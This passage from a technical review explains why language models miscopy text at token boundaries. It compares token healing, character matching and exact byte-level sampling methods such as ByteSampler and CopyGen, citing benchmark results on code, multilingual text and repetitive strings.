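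Xu and colleagues point out that how far to back up is not known in advance, and that the part of the broken token in the prompt may not be exactly one token. One of their German prompts ends after "Stein" in "Steinstufen" (stone steps), but Qwen3's tokenizer puts a boundary after "Ste" in the full word. If "Stein" on its own is a single token, healing removes all of it and then accepts only tokens that begin with "Stein". It rejects the token that ends in "Ste" as too short, although character matching would accept it, so the model cannot write the word in its usual tokens.

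The model completed all of these prompts correctly with byte-level sampling, the method of Hayase and colleagues, so the errors that remain after token healing come from the healing and not from an inability to copy.

### Results on code and question answering

Athiwaratkun and colleagues ran broader tests with two models from 2023, StarCoder and LLaMA 7B. They cut correct programs at different kinds of places, had the model finish them, and measured how many of the finished programs passed their tests. StarCoder's results in Python were:

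| Where the prompt ends | Without matching | With character matching | Prompt shortened to a safe boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a word | 30.3% | 56.6% | 53.4% |
| Inside a group of punctuation marks | 45.1% | 59.4% | 58.3% |
| After the spaces that indent a line | 17.1% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| After another space | 54.1% | 56.1% | 57.5% |
| Inside a run of whitespace | 32.0% | 43.9% | 49.2% |

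Matching restored normal performance on the first two kinds of prompt but left a gap of about five or six points for indentation and runs of whitespace. Athiwaratkun and colleagues attribute the indentation gap to prompts that contain little more than a function's first line and some spaces, which seem to make the model less reliable.

The problem also affected the ordinary, uncut version of the benchmark. Its prompts can end with a line break, and StarCoder's tokenizer often joins a line break and the spaces after it into one token, so a capable model could score very poorly. Character matching raised StarCoder's score from 7.5% to 42.5% in Python and from 27.2% to 44.0% in JavaScript.

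The same paper also tested question answering on SQuAD, which is closer to copying because the answer is a span of the passage. When the prompt included the start of the answer and stopped inside a word, LLaMA 7B got 12.4% of answers exactly right without matching and 40.3% with it.

The method does little harm when a prompt already ends in a complete word. On the three programming languages tested, it changed StarCoder's scores by −1.8 to +0.9 points. A program can therefore leave it on without checking whether the prompt needs repair.

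It is unclear from these tests how many tokens to remove. Athiwaratkun and colleagues write that removing one token is 3.7% worse on average than removing three. But the scores they print are almost the same on average, and for prompts that end inside a word, removing one token did better by 3 to 6 points. Their main results also match the scores for removing one token, although they say they removed three throughout.

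They did compare character matching with randomized training in one small model, which had about 650 million parameters. When the prompt stopped inside a word, the model finished 6.9% of programs correctly without character matching and 16.7% with it. After further training on randomized segmentations, it finished 18.1% without matching and 18.5% with it. So randomization can remove most of the problem by itself, at least in a small model. Part of the gain may come from the extra training, since the score on prompts ending in complete words also rose, from 13.9% to 17.4%.

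### A tokenizer that depends on healing

How much healing matters depends heavily on the tokenizer. Dagan and colleagues trained three versions of a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters, each with a different vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They tested them on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems. The scores are the share of single attempts that passed:

| Tokenizer | HumanEval, no healing | HumanEval, healing | MBPP, no healing | MBPP, healing |
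|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's | 22.6% | 22.8% | 30.0% | 30.1% |
| New, with GPT-4's pretokenization | 21.4% | 21.2% | 28.8% | 28.9% |
| New, with no pretokenization | 0.1% | 18.8% | 23.6% | 23.4% |

For the first two tokenizers, healing made almost no difference. With the tokenizer that had no pretokenization, the model solved 3.5% of the HumanEval problems without healing and 66.1% with it, even with 100 attempts per problem in both cases. Without pretokenization, a token can include spaces and line breaks and even cover a whole line of code, such as a common import statement. Dagan and colleagues think the end of the HumanEval prompts splits one of these long tokens.

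The same model did not need token healing on MBPP, presumably because those prompts end where the token boundary causes no problem. A test on one set of prompts is therefore weak evidence about another set, even with the same model and tokenizer.

### When healing changes the word

Phan and colleagues removed random spans from correct programs and asked CodeLlama-7b to fill the gaps. They gave the model the end of the program first and then the beginning, so it continued straight from the cut. Without repair, 45% of its most probable completions passed the tests. Token healing and character matching each raised this to about 63%.

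They published three of the cases in which healing still failed. In all three, the name that the model had to finish was in the context:

| Name in the program | Its tokens | End of the prompt | Model's version without healing | Model's version with healing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delimeter | (del, imeter) | delim | delimter | delimiter |
| collatz | (coll, atz) | colla | collazt | collapse |
| palindrome | (pal, ind, rome) | palindr | palindrone | palindreome |

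The first name is the programmer's misspelling of "delimiter". It occurs twice before the cut, in the function's first line and in the description below it, so the model only had to copy it. Healing produced the correct spelling instead. Python cannot run that line because the program has no variable called "delimiter". The healed version is still a copying error, and it is harder for a reader to notice than "delimter".

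Phan and colleagues attribute the first two failures to probability, because the correctly spelled "delimiter" and the word "collapse" are each a single token and more likely than the names in the program. They attribute the third to healing that did not go back far enough.

The printed tokens suggest a different cause for all three cases. In the third, the model wrote (pal, indre, ome), so healing must have removed both "ind" and "r" and required a token that begins with "indr". If it had removed only "r", the correct token "rome" would have been available. Healing therefore seems to have gone back too far rather than not far enough. The same requirement would exclude "del", which is too short to cover "delim", and "coll", which is too short to cover "colla".

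This fits Dagan and colleagues' version of healing, which Phan and colleagues cite. On this reading, the model wrote "delimiter" because the rule had already excluded the first token of the right answer, "delimeter", and not because "delimiter" is the more common word. Healing by one token would have allowed "imeter" after "del", the same two tokens as in the source. It would not have helped with "collatz", because that prompt ends in (col, la) and the name needs a boundary after "coll".

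The model could copy the name away from the cut. In the line after the healed one, which contained `odd_collapse`, it correctly wrote `odd_collatz`.

Probability may still explain other cases. When healing allows both spellings, the choice depends on how much the source text raises the probability of the rarer one. Names with typos and unusual surnames are therefore most likely to be miscopied, since a common word often begins with the same letters.

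### Mismatches that healing leaves in place

Healing can remove one kind of difference in leading whitespace. If the prompt ends with a space, healing drops the space and lets the model generate it as part of the next word's usual token. For example, after the prompt "This is a␣", GPT-2 would have to write "fine" without healing, but with healing it can write "␣fine", the form the word would have in a source written in ordinary prose.

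Token healing has no effect when both forms are canonical, as when the copy of "␣ban" follows an opening quotation mark or starts a sentence. The model still has to convert one form to the other.

Healing also acts only where the prompt ends, so it has no effect on a mismatch later in the copy, such as a name that is in lower case in the source but must be in capitals in the copy. A program that inserts fixed text while the model is writing has to heal again after every insertion. Healing the start also does not help the model stop inside a token, as it must when copying "ba" from "␣ban".

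In some cases, healing could make copying harder. Most of the models that Jang and colleagues tested copied phrases such as "サーミ能" worse as canonical tokens than when a program split the phrases between characters. If a prompt stops after ミ, a method that restores the canonical tokens leads the model back to the pair of tokens that it copies badly.

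## Exact methods that sum over segmentations

Token healing requires guessing how many tokens to remove from the end of a prompt. Probability theory gives the correct prediction without that guess. The correct probability of a next character is the probability that the model writes a text beginning with the prompt's characters plus that character, divided by the probability that it writes a text beginning with the prompt's characters. Both probabilities include every way of splitting the text into tokens.

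Vieira and colleagues first express this as a loop that generates whole texts and discards those that do not begin with the prompt. The loop would discard nearly every text, so exact methods get the same result by adding up probabilities.

### The sum over coverings

A *covering* of a string S is a token sequence whose text begins with S and whose last token is needed to reach the end of S. The last token can extend past the end. For example, the single token "␣ban" and the sequence (␣, b, a) are both coverings of "␣ba".

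Suppose someone takes any output that begins with S and reads its tokens from the left until the text reaches the end of S. The tokens read so far are a covering, and there is only one such covering for each output. Vieira and colleagues use this to replace a sum over infinitely many texts with a finite one:

prefix probability of S = Σ P(T), over all coverings T of S.

Here P(T) is the probability that the output starts with the tokens T, which is the product of the model's next-token probabilities. The probability of a next character c is then a ratio of two such sums:

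P(c | S) = prefix probability of Sc / prefix probability of S.

To try this on the invented tokenizer, add the merges a+t, b+at and ␣+bat, so that "␣bat" is also a single token. The string "␣ba" now has seven coverings. Suppose that, after some earlier text, the model gives them these probabilities:

| Covering of "␣ba" | Probability | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| (␣ban) | 0.60 | n |
| (␣bat) | 0.15 | t |
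| (␣, b, a) | 0.05 | depends on the next token |
| (␣, ban), (␣, bat), (␣, b, an), (␣, b, at) | almost 0 | n or t |

The total is 0.80, and the other 0.20 belongs to texts that do not begin with "␣ba". Almost all of the prefix probability of "␣ban" comes from the single token, so the probability of "n" is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. The probability of "t" is 0.15/0.80, or about 0.19, and the remaining 0.06 belongs to words such as "␣bad". Typing "␣ba" raises the probability of "␣ban" from 0.60 to 0.75, which is consistent with the chain rule.

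The standard procedure conditions on (␣, b, a) alone. This ignores 0.75 of the 0.80 probability, and in the remainder the next letter is almost never "n" or "t". If the model gives "n" a probability of 0.002 after these tokens, as Llama 3.2 1B gave "g" after "processin", the prediction for "n" falls from 0.75 to 0.002.

A program can also use the coverings without predicting single characters. It picks one covering at random in proportion to its probability (here, "␣ban" three times out of four), and the model then continues with ordinary tokens. The program needs to do this only once, at the end of the prompt.

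This matters for copying because the model assigns the 0.60 from a position before the cut. If "the" comes before the word in both the source and the copy, the last token before the word is "e" in both, so an induction head can match it and promote "␣ban" as usual. The sum therefore avoids both suspected causes of errors at a cut, the failed match on "a" and the model's learned tendency not to predict "n", but it doesn't show which one is responsible.

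### Adding up the most probable coverings

Summing over coverings is difficult because a string can have many. With GPT-2's vocabulary, "Hello, worl" has 36,608, and the number can grow exponentially with the length of the string.

Most coverings have hardly any probability. The three most probable coverings of "Hello, worl" hold more than 99.9% of the total. The most probable one that ends exactly at the "l" ranks seventh, with 0.0018%. The tokens that the standard procedure gives the model also end there, so their probability is at most 0.0018%.

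Vieira and colleagues find the coverings by going through the prompt one character at a time:

1. Start with an empty token sequence.
2. If a sequence's text already extends past the current position, keep the sequence when its next character matches the prompt and drop it otherwise.
3. If its text ends at the current position, extend it with every token that begins with the next character of the prompt.
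4. After the last character, add up the probabilities of the sequences that remain.

The full method gives the exact sum, but its computation can grow exponentially. The practical version keeps only the K most probable groups after each character, so its computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. The members of a group differ only in their unfinished last token.

The researchers tested this version on the first 4,000 bytes of a WikiText test set, with four models of up to 14 billion parameters. The predictions with K = 8 were very close to those with K = 128. Llama 3.1 8B processed about 27 bytes per second at K = 8 and 3 at K = 128. Its average error at K = 8, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.00004, compared with 0.18 for token healing, an approximation that needs less computation. However, the K = 128 reference is itself an approximation, so the small error shows that the sum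 changes little between K = 8 and K = 128 but doesn't prove that it is exactly right.

### Searching backwards from the cut

Phan and colleagues shorten the sum by leaving out non-canonical coverings. This makes the search much easier with BPE, because once the last token's starting position is fixed, the tokens before it must be the canonical encoding of the preceding text, leaving only one possibility to examine.

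For "␣ba", the search has three steps:

- The last token begins with "a". The text before it encodes to (␣, b), and the candidates are "a", "an" and "at". Only (␣, b, a) is canonical.
- The last token begins with "ba". The text before it is a space, and the candidates are "ban" and "bat". The tokenizer would merge either one with the space, so neither sequence is canonical.
- The last token begins with "␣ba". The candidates are "␣ban" and "␣bat", and both are canonical.

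Three of the seven coverings remain. The program must run the model at most L × M times, where L is the length of the prompt and M is the length of the longest token. In practice it needs far fewer runs, because the encodings overlap and the program can reuse earlier results.

After that, each new byte requires only one more set of next-token probabilities, however long the text is. To find the coverings of the prompt plus "n", the program keeps the old coverings in which "n" comes next. It then adds the canonical encoding of the whole prompt followed by each token that begins with "n".

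The search assumes that removing the last tokens from a canonical sequence leaves a canonical sequence. This assumption fails for the many tokenizers whose pretokenization depends on later characters, such as OLMo 2's. Hayase and colleagues therefore list the method as suitable for SentencePiece tokenizers, such as those of Llama 2 and early Mistral models, but not for the kind that Llama 3 and Qwen use.

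### A tree of valid coverings

Hayase and colleagues designed ByteSampler for those newer tokenizers. It arranges the canonical coverings in a tree, where each path from the root to a leaf is one covering:

1. Start from the tree of all token sequences.
2. Remove every branch that disagrees with the prompt or continues after a token has reached the prompt's end.
3. Remove every branch with two adjacent tokens that the tokenizer would never put side by side.
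4. Run the model on the tokens that remain, and multiply the probabilities along each path.

The third step only needs to check adjacent pairs, because a sequence of BPE tokens is canonical exactly when every adjacent pair is. When pretokenization depends on text that has not arrived yet, the program keeps a branch for each possibility and drops the wrong ones later.

The tree stays small because each BPE token depends on only a limited amount of the text that follows. Far enough from the end of the prompt, every covering has the same tokens, which form a single trunk, so the tree branches only near the end. One run of the model at a branching point also gives the probabilities of all the tokens that could come next, even if there are thousands. As each new byte arrives, the program extends the branches that end there, removes those that do not match, and moves any settled tokens into the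 trunk.

Hayase and colleagues compared the cost of the exact methods on 10,000 passages of 100 characters. On average, ordinary encoding needed 23.5 tokens per passage:

| Method | Coverings in the sum | Extra tokens for the model to process |
|---|---|---|
| Vieira and colleagues, full sum | all | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Phan and colleagues | canonical | 49.5, or 2.1 with reuse of earlier results |
| Hayase and colleagues | canonical | 0.7 |

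The first figure is an estimate of what the full sum would take. Nobody could run it.

Correcting only the end of the prompt with ByteSampler takes almost no extra time. For completions of 512 bytes from Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary sampling took 2.85 seconds and ByteSampler took 2.84. When ByteSampler generated the whole completion one byte at a time, it took 13.7 seconds, because it had to query the model for each byte instead of each token. A copying program rarely needs this slower mode.

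### In what sense these methods are exact

Vieira and colleagues' full sum reproduces the model's own distribution over text, including the probability it assigns to non-canonical token sequences. Their faster version also includes non-canonical sequences, but it is approximate because it drops improbable groups of sequences.

Phan et al. and Hayase et al. use "exact" to mean that their results match the model's distribution over text, except for the probability on non-canonical sequences, which they discard. Phan et al. justify this by pointing out that such sequences cannot occur in the data the model is meant to imitate.

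Even these two methods differ slightly. ByteSampler requires the tokens that overlap the prompt to be canonical. It doesn't restrict the tokens after that unless it is generating byte by byte, in which case it keeps checking. Hayase and colleagues describe Phan and colleagues' method as allowing a non-canonical final pair. Phan and colleagues do check the whole covering in their search, but they make this check optional when generating new bytes.

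ByteSampler and the beam method predict ordinary text almost equally well. Hayase and colleagues ran both with the same small Llama 3 model on 10,000 passages from OLMo 2's training data, and both had a loss of 0.986 nats per byte once K was at least 3. ByteSampler was about five times as fast as the beam method at K = 3. The beam method ran out of matching sequences on 25.6% of passages at K = 1 and on 1.4% to 1.5% at K = 3 or above.

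On WikiText, by contrast, Vieira and colleagues found that their sum lowered the loss by 16% to 19% compared with the canonical tokenization alone. For Llama 3.1 8B, the loss fell from 0.66 to 0.53 bits per byte, a reduction of about 500 bits over the 4,000 bytes. In other experiments, blocking non-canonical tokens gained only one or two bits per text. The unusual spacing around WikiText's punctuation may explain part of this surprisingly large gap.

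For copying, discarded sequences could matter if the source text was split into unusual tokens in the context. A model with (␣, b, a, n) in its recent context may give that sequence a significant share of the probability, which the full sum would include but a method that counts only canonical coverings would omit. The full sum would also remain correct for models trained on randomized segmentations, though Vieira and colleagues expect the beam method to need a large K for these models.

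### Predicting the next character

Hayase and colleagues tested ByteSampler on prompts cut at random characters, with 100,000 English and 100,000 Chinese documents. They measured how often the most likely next character was the right one:

| Method | English, OLMo 2 1B | Chinese, Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard encoding | 29.5% | 32.8% |
| Token healing, one token | 71.6% | 49.2% |
| Character matching, two tokens | 76.3% | 49.6% |
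| Character matching, four tokens | 75.4% | 49.0% |
| ByteSampler | 81.6% | 52.7% |

The ceiling is lower in Chinese because each character carries more information and is harder to predict. Removing four tokens gave slightly worse results than removing two in both languages. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the model often writes the removed text back in unusual pieces, which make its next prediction worse.

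A separate measurement suggests that the conversion loses little of the model's ability. ByteSampler predicted the English text at 0.87 bits per character, compared with 0.85 for the same model predicting whole tokens from proper boundaries and 6.94 for the standard encoding.

### Filling gaps in code

Phan and colleagues also applied their byte-level method to the fill-in-the-middle task on which they tested healing with CodeLlama-7b. The scores are the share of completions that passed the programs' tests:

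| Method | Most probable completion | At least one of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 45.0% | 66.5% |
| Token healing and character matching | 62.7% to 63.0% | 82.9% to 83.8% |
| Byte-level probabilities | 63.9% | 84.3% |

The headline improvement of 18% is measured against a baseline with no repair. The exact method improved on the repairs that need less computation by only 0.5 to 1.5 points.

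Putting the text before the gap first in the prompt and the text after it second also avoids the cut altogether, because a marker then separates the broken word from the model's output. With ten attempts, CodeLlama-7b scored about 84% in that order too. Phan and colleagues argue that continuing directly from the earlier code is more natural for a model, but in this test the advantage was only a fraction of a point.

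Hayase and colleagues used a version of the same benchmark that left out the text after the gap. A small Qwen3 model completed 56.5% of programs correctly without repair, 71.6% to 74.1% with healing methods and 82.4% with ByteSampler. ByteSampler's margin over healing is much larger here, but the model, the prompt and the implementation of healing all differ, so it is unclear which of these explains the larger margin.

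The two papers also point out that always choosing the most probable byte can produce different output from always choosing the most probable token. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.4, and two others, which both begin with "b", have 0.3 each. Choosing by token selects the first, while choosing by byte selects "b", which has a total probability of 0.6. The methods are exact for plain random sampling.

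Choosing by byte instead of by token made little difference in ByteSampler's code tests, which scored 82.4% by byte and 82.0% by token. The difference was larger for CodeLlama-7b, which solved 32.3% of HumanEval problems when it generated tokens and 28.7% when Phan and colleagues had it generate bytes. On another set of problems, its score rose from 40.6% with tokens to 42.4% with bytes. For copying after a cut, choosing one covering and then returning to ordinary tokens avoids most of this difference.

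### Every cut repaired in the repeat-after-me test

Xu and colleagues also applied ByteSampler to their copying prompts. With it, Qwen3-32B completed 100% of the cut tokens correctly in Chinese, German and code, compared with at most about 16% without repair.

The four other models they tested with it also reached 100% on every kind of text they tried. The costs varied more. This table gives the average number of extra *forward passes*, or runs of the model, compared with ordinary sampling:

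| Model | Chinese | German | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.65 | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| Hunyuan-4B | 1.38 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 0.17 | 0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | – | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| Mistral Nemo | – | 0.41 | −0.93 |

(The paper's text gives the range for Qwen3-32B as 0.12 to 1.17, but the lowest value in its table is 0.65. OLMo 2's costs are identical to Qwen's, which may be a copying mistake, since the same table repeats OLMo 2's German accuracies under code.)

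The overhead can be negative because ByteSampler can need fewer model runs than ordinary sampling. Suppose a prompt ends in a closing bracket, but the correct token would have combined the bracket with a colon. Ordinary sampling processes the bracket and then generates the colon. ByteSampler can select the combined token from the position before the bracket, so the model never processes the bracket alone. This would save about one run per prompt, which is close to the figure for Mistral Nemo.

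ByteSampler also did better than shortening the prompt to a proper boundary. Xu and colleagues attribute this to ByteSampler's prompt containing more of the answer.

A perfect score on what appears to be more than 29,000 prompts is remarkable. However, a copy counts as correct if the model finishes the text of the cut token, so the test does not measure errors later in the sentence. The evaluation is also not independent, because Hayase, Liu and Smith, who developed ByteSampler with Oh, are among Xu's co-authors. Gemma 3 was in the main experiment but is missing from the repair results, probably because ByteSampler does not support its tokenizer.

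### What a program needs from the model

Like token healing, a sum over coverings needs the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, but at several positions. The program must also be able to choose the exact tokens the model reads. Someone who runs an open model can meet both requirements. A list of the few most probable tokens can omit the start of a covering, so the result would no longer be exact. Such a list might still often be enough in practice for copying, because the source usually makes one token very likely.

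Otherwise, the company that runs the model has to apply the repair. Xu and colleagues advise these inference providers to combine a repair at generation time with ordinary deterministic tokenization in training. A provider may not have done this, so users can check its current documentation or try a few copies that stop inside a known token, such as after the first character of 都是.

According to Hayase and colleagues, neither ByteSampler nor the method of Phan and colleagues supports the tokenizers of some models, including Gemma 1 to 3 and Kimi K2. The beam method works with any tokenizer of the usual kinds but is slower, particularly with long prompts. After a 1,000-byte prompt, it took at least 25 seconds to produce 100 bytes, while ByteSampler took 3 seconds.

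### Errors that remain after exact conditioning

An exact method recovers the model's probabilities, which may favor text that differs from the source. If the source contains the misspelled variable name "delimeter" and the prompt ends after "delim", the sum includes both the correct tokens (del, imeter) and the single token "delimiter". If the model gives the common spelling three times the probability of the misspelling, an exact method will write the common spelling three times out of four.

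The same applies when a model skips a line, paraphrases a sentence or copies from the wrong place, because exact methods preserve the model's distribution, including these tendencies. Like token healing, exact methods also don't help when the copy needs different leading whitespace or capitalization.

Exact methods also do not remove the difficulty of stopping inside a token. Summing over segmentations corrects the prefix probability of "␣processin" after "natural language", but nearly all of that probability comes from the token "␣processing". If a model has to copy the truncated form and stop, the most likely next letter is still "g", even when the model generates one byte at a time.

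## Telling boundary errors from other copy errors

A model can skip a letter, stop early or swap in a similar word for many reasons, and the wrong text alone seldom shows which. The missing "d" in "Worlwide" is typical of a boundary error, but it can also happen when a model loses its place in a long string. Repeating the run with small changes can narrow down the cause.

### Finding the first error

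The tester first compares the output with the source span to find the first wrong character, since that error may have caused any later ones. The tester then applies the round-trip test to the tokens up to that point followed by the correct remaining text, which reveals any forced cut. If the sequence passes, the tester compares its tokens with those of the source. If they are the same, a mismatch cannot explain the error, but incomplete tokens, such as those in "サーミ能", still could.

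The position of the error also helps to identify the cause. A cut at the end of the prompt directly affects only the first few letters of the output. An error 300 words into a reply needs another explanation, unless a program inserted text just before it.

### Four ways to repeat the run

| Change | If the copy becomes correct | If the copy still fails |
|---|---|---|
| Same string, different tokens in the source | The tokens mattered, because no letter changed | The model may misread the new tokens or still avoid the token it needs |
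| Prompt shortened to a token boundary | The error depended on where the prompt ended | The cause lies elsewhere, or the new end is not a boundary of the full text |
| Source or copy moved so that both have the same tokens | A mismatch is the likely cause, but the surroundings changed too | A mismatch is not the only cause |
| Exact byte-level sampling | The forced cut caused the error | The model itself favours the wrong text, or the copy needs different canonical tokens |

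The first change requires software that accepts token IDs instead of text, so it is practical mainly with open models. If the prompt ends in "␣ba", the tester replaces the source token "␣ban" with (␣, b, a, n). If the model then copies the text correctly, that suggests the original error came from the induction heads failing to find a match, because the change does not affect the model's learned tendency to avoid "n". As a control, the tester can split an unrelated word in the prompt to check whether unusual tokens anywhere have the same effect.

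Shortening the prompt removes both suspected causes, so it cannot show which one caused the error. It also removes part of the answer, which should make the task slightly harder, so an improvement is stronger evidence than a failure to improve.

The third change works better if the tester moves the source rather than the copy, because the model then still has to write the same text in the same place. If the model has to write "ban" after a quotation mark, the tester can put the source in quotation marks too. The quotation marks might also draw attention to the word, so the tester can use "fan" as a control. In the invented vocabulary, "fan" encodes to (f, an) after a quotation mark and (␣, f, an) after a space, so moving it leaves its letters in the same tokens. If the move helps "ban" but not "fan", the tokens are the better explanation.

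Exact sampling with ByteSampler is the most specific of the four tests, because it corrects only for where the prompt ends. If the model still writes "delimiter" for "delimeter", the prompt's endpoint did not cause the error. The tester should compare many random samples from each method, since always choosing the most probable byte can change the output for unrelated reasons.

One corrected run after any of these changes proves little. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the score of the correct source token and that of its strongest competitor. In Qwen3-8B, the gap was usually large when the model copied a token correctly, but when it wrote a wrong token, the correct one was typically only slightly behind. Almost any change to the prompt might reverse such a close decision, so a tester needs many spans and should count both the failures a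 change repairs and the correct copies it breaks.

### Long and repetitive strings

If none of the four changes helps, repetition is a good cause to check next. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to repeat strings made of only two symbols, with 50 strings in each of five length ranges from 128 to about 4,000 symbols. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all failed on a substantial fraction of the strings, and accuracy on longer ones often fell well below 50%. The models also made errors when converting a list of 200 to 500 measurements into a Python list.

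To test repetition directly, Wen and colleagues repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then flipped some symbols at random. The models copied the whole string correctly less often when more blocks had no flipped symbols. This held for all three models and every block length.

They also used "000" and "111" as the two symbols, instead of "0" and "1", when a tokenizer tended to merge adjacent zeros and ones. Many tokenizers group digits in threes, so each symbol should then be one token in both the source and the copy. For other strings they used "a" and "b", because every tokenizer in the test has a token for each letter. A tokenizer could still merge neighbouring letters into "ab", so the control is only partial.

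Wen and colleagues propose that models mix two ways of copying. A model can find the source symbol by its position, or it can look for a stretch of source text that resembles the last few symbols of the copy, much as an induction head does. Many places in a repetitive string look alike, so the second method often leads to the wrong one. Consistent with this, when a small model they trained failed on a 100-symbol string, its last layer spread its attention over wrong tokens at regular intervals. They could not inspect attention in the commercial models.

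In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a related failure, in which models end a copy at the wrong point. They compared random strings of lower-case letters, strings in which each letter repeated about 100 times on average, and strings of a single letter, with 50 trials for each length and type. Leading models copied the random strings almost perfectly, but on long runs of one letter they sometimes stopped early or kept going far too long.

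After 400 copies of "a", the recent text looks the same as it did after 300, so a model needs information about its position to stop at the right point. Guo and colleagues prove that some transformers must eventually lose this information. In the designs their proof covers, position affects only how strongly tokens attend to each other, and the effect stops changing beyond some distance. Because computers round numbers, one more identical token eventually makes no difference to the prediction. If the model is still correctly writing "a" at that point, it will continue indefinitely. The proof does not cover RoPE, the position method in most current models, but small RoPE models also failed on long runs in their experiments.

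Tokenization could still contribute to errors in copying repeated letters. A tokenizer may merge the letters, so that a run of 101 becomes twelve eight-letter tokens and a five-letter remainder. The model would then have to reproduce the right number of eight-letter tokens and the right remainder. If its copies tend to be wrong by multiples of eight letters, it is probably losing count of tokens. Splitting the same run into single-letter tokens would test this.

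### Contracts, papers, code and keys

Zhang and colleagues tested more ordinary material by having models extract clauses from contracts, quote evidence from scientific papers, reproduce a block of Python code, and copy a random string in the style of a private key. The test sets had 141, 145, 229 and 250 items. An answer counted only if it matched exactly, but the scoring ignored outer whitespace, blank lines and, in code, some differences in indentation, so it could miss an error in a leading space.

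CopyGen is their method for correcting copies during generation. The table gives the percentage of exact copies:

| Model | Contracts | Papers | Code | Random keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3 | 77.2 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-8B with CopyGen | 34.8 | 86.2 | 96.5 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 96.5 | 94.5 | 97.8 | 90.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 19.2 | 41.4 | 96.1 | 42.8 |
| Ministral-8B with CopyGen | 22.7 | 88.3 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
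| Ministral-8B, fine-tuned | 98.6 | 92.4 | 99.6 | 98.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 33.3 | 80.0 | 65.5 | 81.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 41.8 | 80.0 | 90.8 | 78.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.0 | 77.2 | 97.4 | 99.2 |

Zhang and colleagues call the last three frontier models, but GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite are small, cheap models from 2025.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied 99.2% of the random keys exactly, even though they break into short, irregular tokens, but only 56% of the contract clauses, which are ordinary English. It also failed on the two-symbol strings of Wen and colleagues, so repetition seems to matter more than irregular tokens.

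The low contract scores probably have several causes. The model has to find the right clauses and put them into JSON, which represents a line break or quotation mark inside a string with a special code. These codes can change the tokens in the copy. Asking for the same clauses as plain text would show how much the JSON format matters. Fine-tuning raised the contract scores above 96% without changing the tokenizer, so the tokens did not make the task impossible. But as with BART, fine-tuning may have taught the models to convert one set of tokens to another.

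Zhang and colleagues traced an error in which a model copying a random key wrote "Ipv" where the source had "IPv", with everything around it correct. They say this is not a boundary error, but they mean the boundary of the copied span, where the model has to stop, so their statement doesn't rule out tokenization as the cause.

A forced cut is unlikely, because the error came in the middle of the model's own output. A mismatch is also unlikely if the letters before "IPv" had the same tokens in both places. The plot shows a single score for "IPv", which suggests that it is one token and that another token scored slightly higher. A copying head also raises the probability of similar tokens, including those with different capitals, which could explain the error. Splitting "IPv" into single letters in the source would test this.

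Their other example has no obvious connection to tokens. A model had to copy a laboratory procedure of at least two sentences but stopped after the first.

### Making the model follow the source

CopyGen adds small trained components to a model without changing the model itself. It generates a copy in four steps:

1. It finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the output that also occurs in the source.
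2. If the run has at least five tokens, one component decides whether to start copying.
3. Another component proposes how many of the next source tokens to copy.
4. The model scores the proposed tokens one by one. A third component adjusts the gap between each token and its strongest competitor, and CopyGen outputs the tokens up to the first one whose adjusted gap is not positive.

The adjustment has to raise a correct token that is slightly behind and lower a source token that comes after the end of the span, and a fixed bonus cannot do both. Adding one point to every gap raised Qwen3-8B's average on the three realistic tasks from 58.0% to only 59.5%, while the trained component raised it to 72.9%.

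CopyGen raised exact copies from 51.9% to 70.3%, averaged over three models and all four tasks. Ministral-8B copied every random key correctly with CopyGen, which in copy mode proposes only the source's own tokens. The model's earlier failures on 57% of the keys therefore probably did not come from a need for different tokens.

CopyGen's design helps less when the tokens differ. If only the first word of a copy has different tokens, the method can take over once five later tokens match. If the whole copy is in capitals, CopyGen may never find five matching tokens. It also accepts or rejects each source token whole, so it cannot stop partway through one. CopyGen scored lowest on the contract task, where JSON can change the tokens, but the difficulty of choosing the right clauses may also explain this.

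### Architectures built for copying

Some researchers change the model itself. *Copy-Paste Language Models* adds a second output to a transformer, next to the usual one that scores every token in the vocabulary. The new output, called the copy-paste head, gives a probability α to each earlier position in the context. Its probability for a token v is the sum over the positions that hold that token:

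P_copy(v) = Σ α(j), over all earlier positions j that hold v.

The model then mixes the two outputs:

P(v) = (1 − λ) P_ordinary(v) + λ P_copy(v).

It computes the weight λ at each step from two learned signals. One turns copying on, and the other switches back to the ordinary output when no earlier position has a suitable token.

By this definition, the head cannot convert tokens. If the source has "␣ban" and the copy needs "ban", P_copy(ban) is zero unless "ban" also occurs elsewhere in the context, so the ordinary output must supply the word. With λ = 0.9, the final probability of "ban" would be only 10% even if the ordinary output gave it 100%. The model can avoid this by lowering λ, but then the new head contributes nothing to that word. At a forced cut, the head could point at a separate "n" in the context, but not at the last letter inside "␣ban".

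The benefits seem to have other sources. About 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web text, occur earlier in the same 4,000-token context, so copying whole tokens is often useful. The paper attributes most of the gain to training, because the new head passes back information that the ordinary output largely loses when the vocabulary is large. Byte-level versions, which cannot have this token mismatch, did no better with the head than without it.

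The experiments also include a copying failure unrelated to token boundaries. The researchers gave models a sequence of random token IDs twice in a row, so the source and the copy had identical tokens. When the total length was 2,048 tokens, an ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters predicted the second half worse than a uniform guess over the vocabulary would, even though that length was within its training range. The versions with a copy-paste head that could attend to the whole text predicted the second half almost perfectly.

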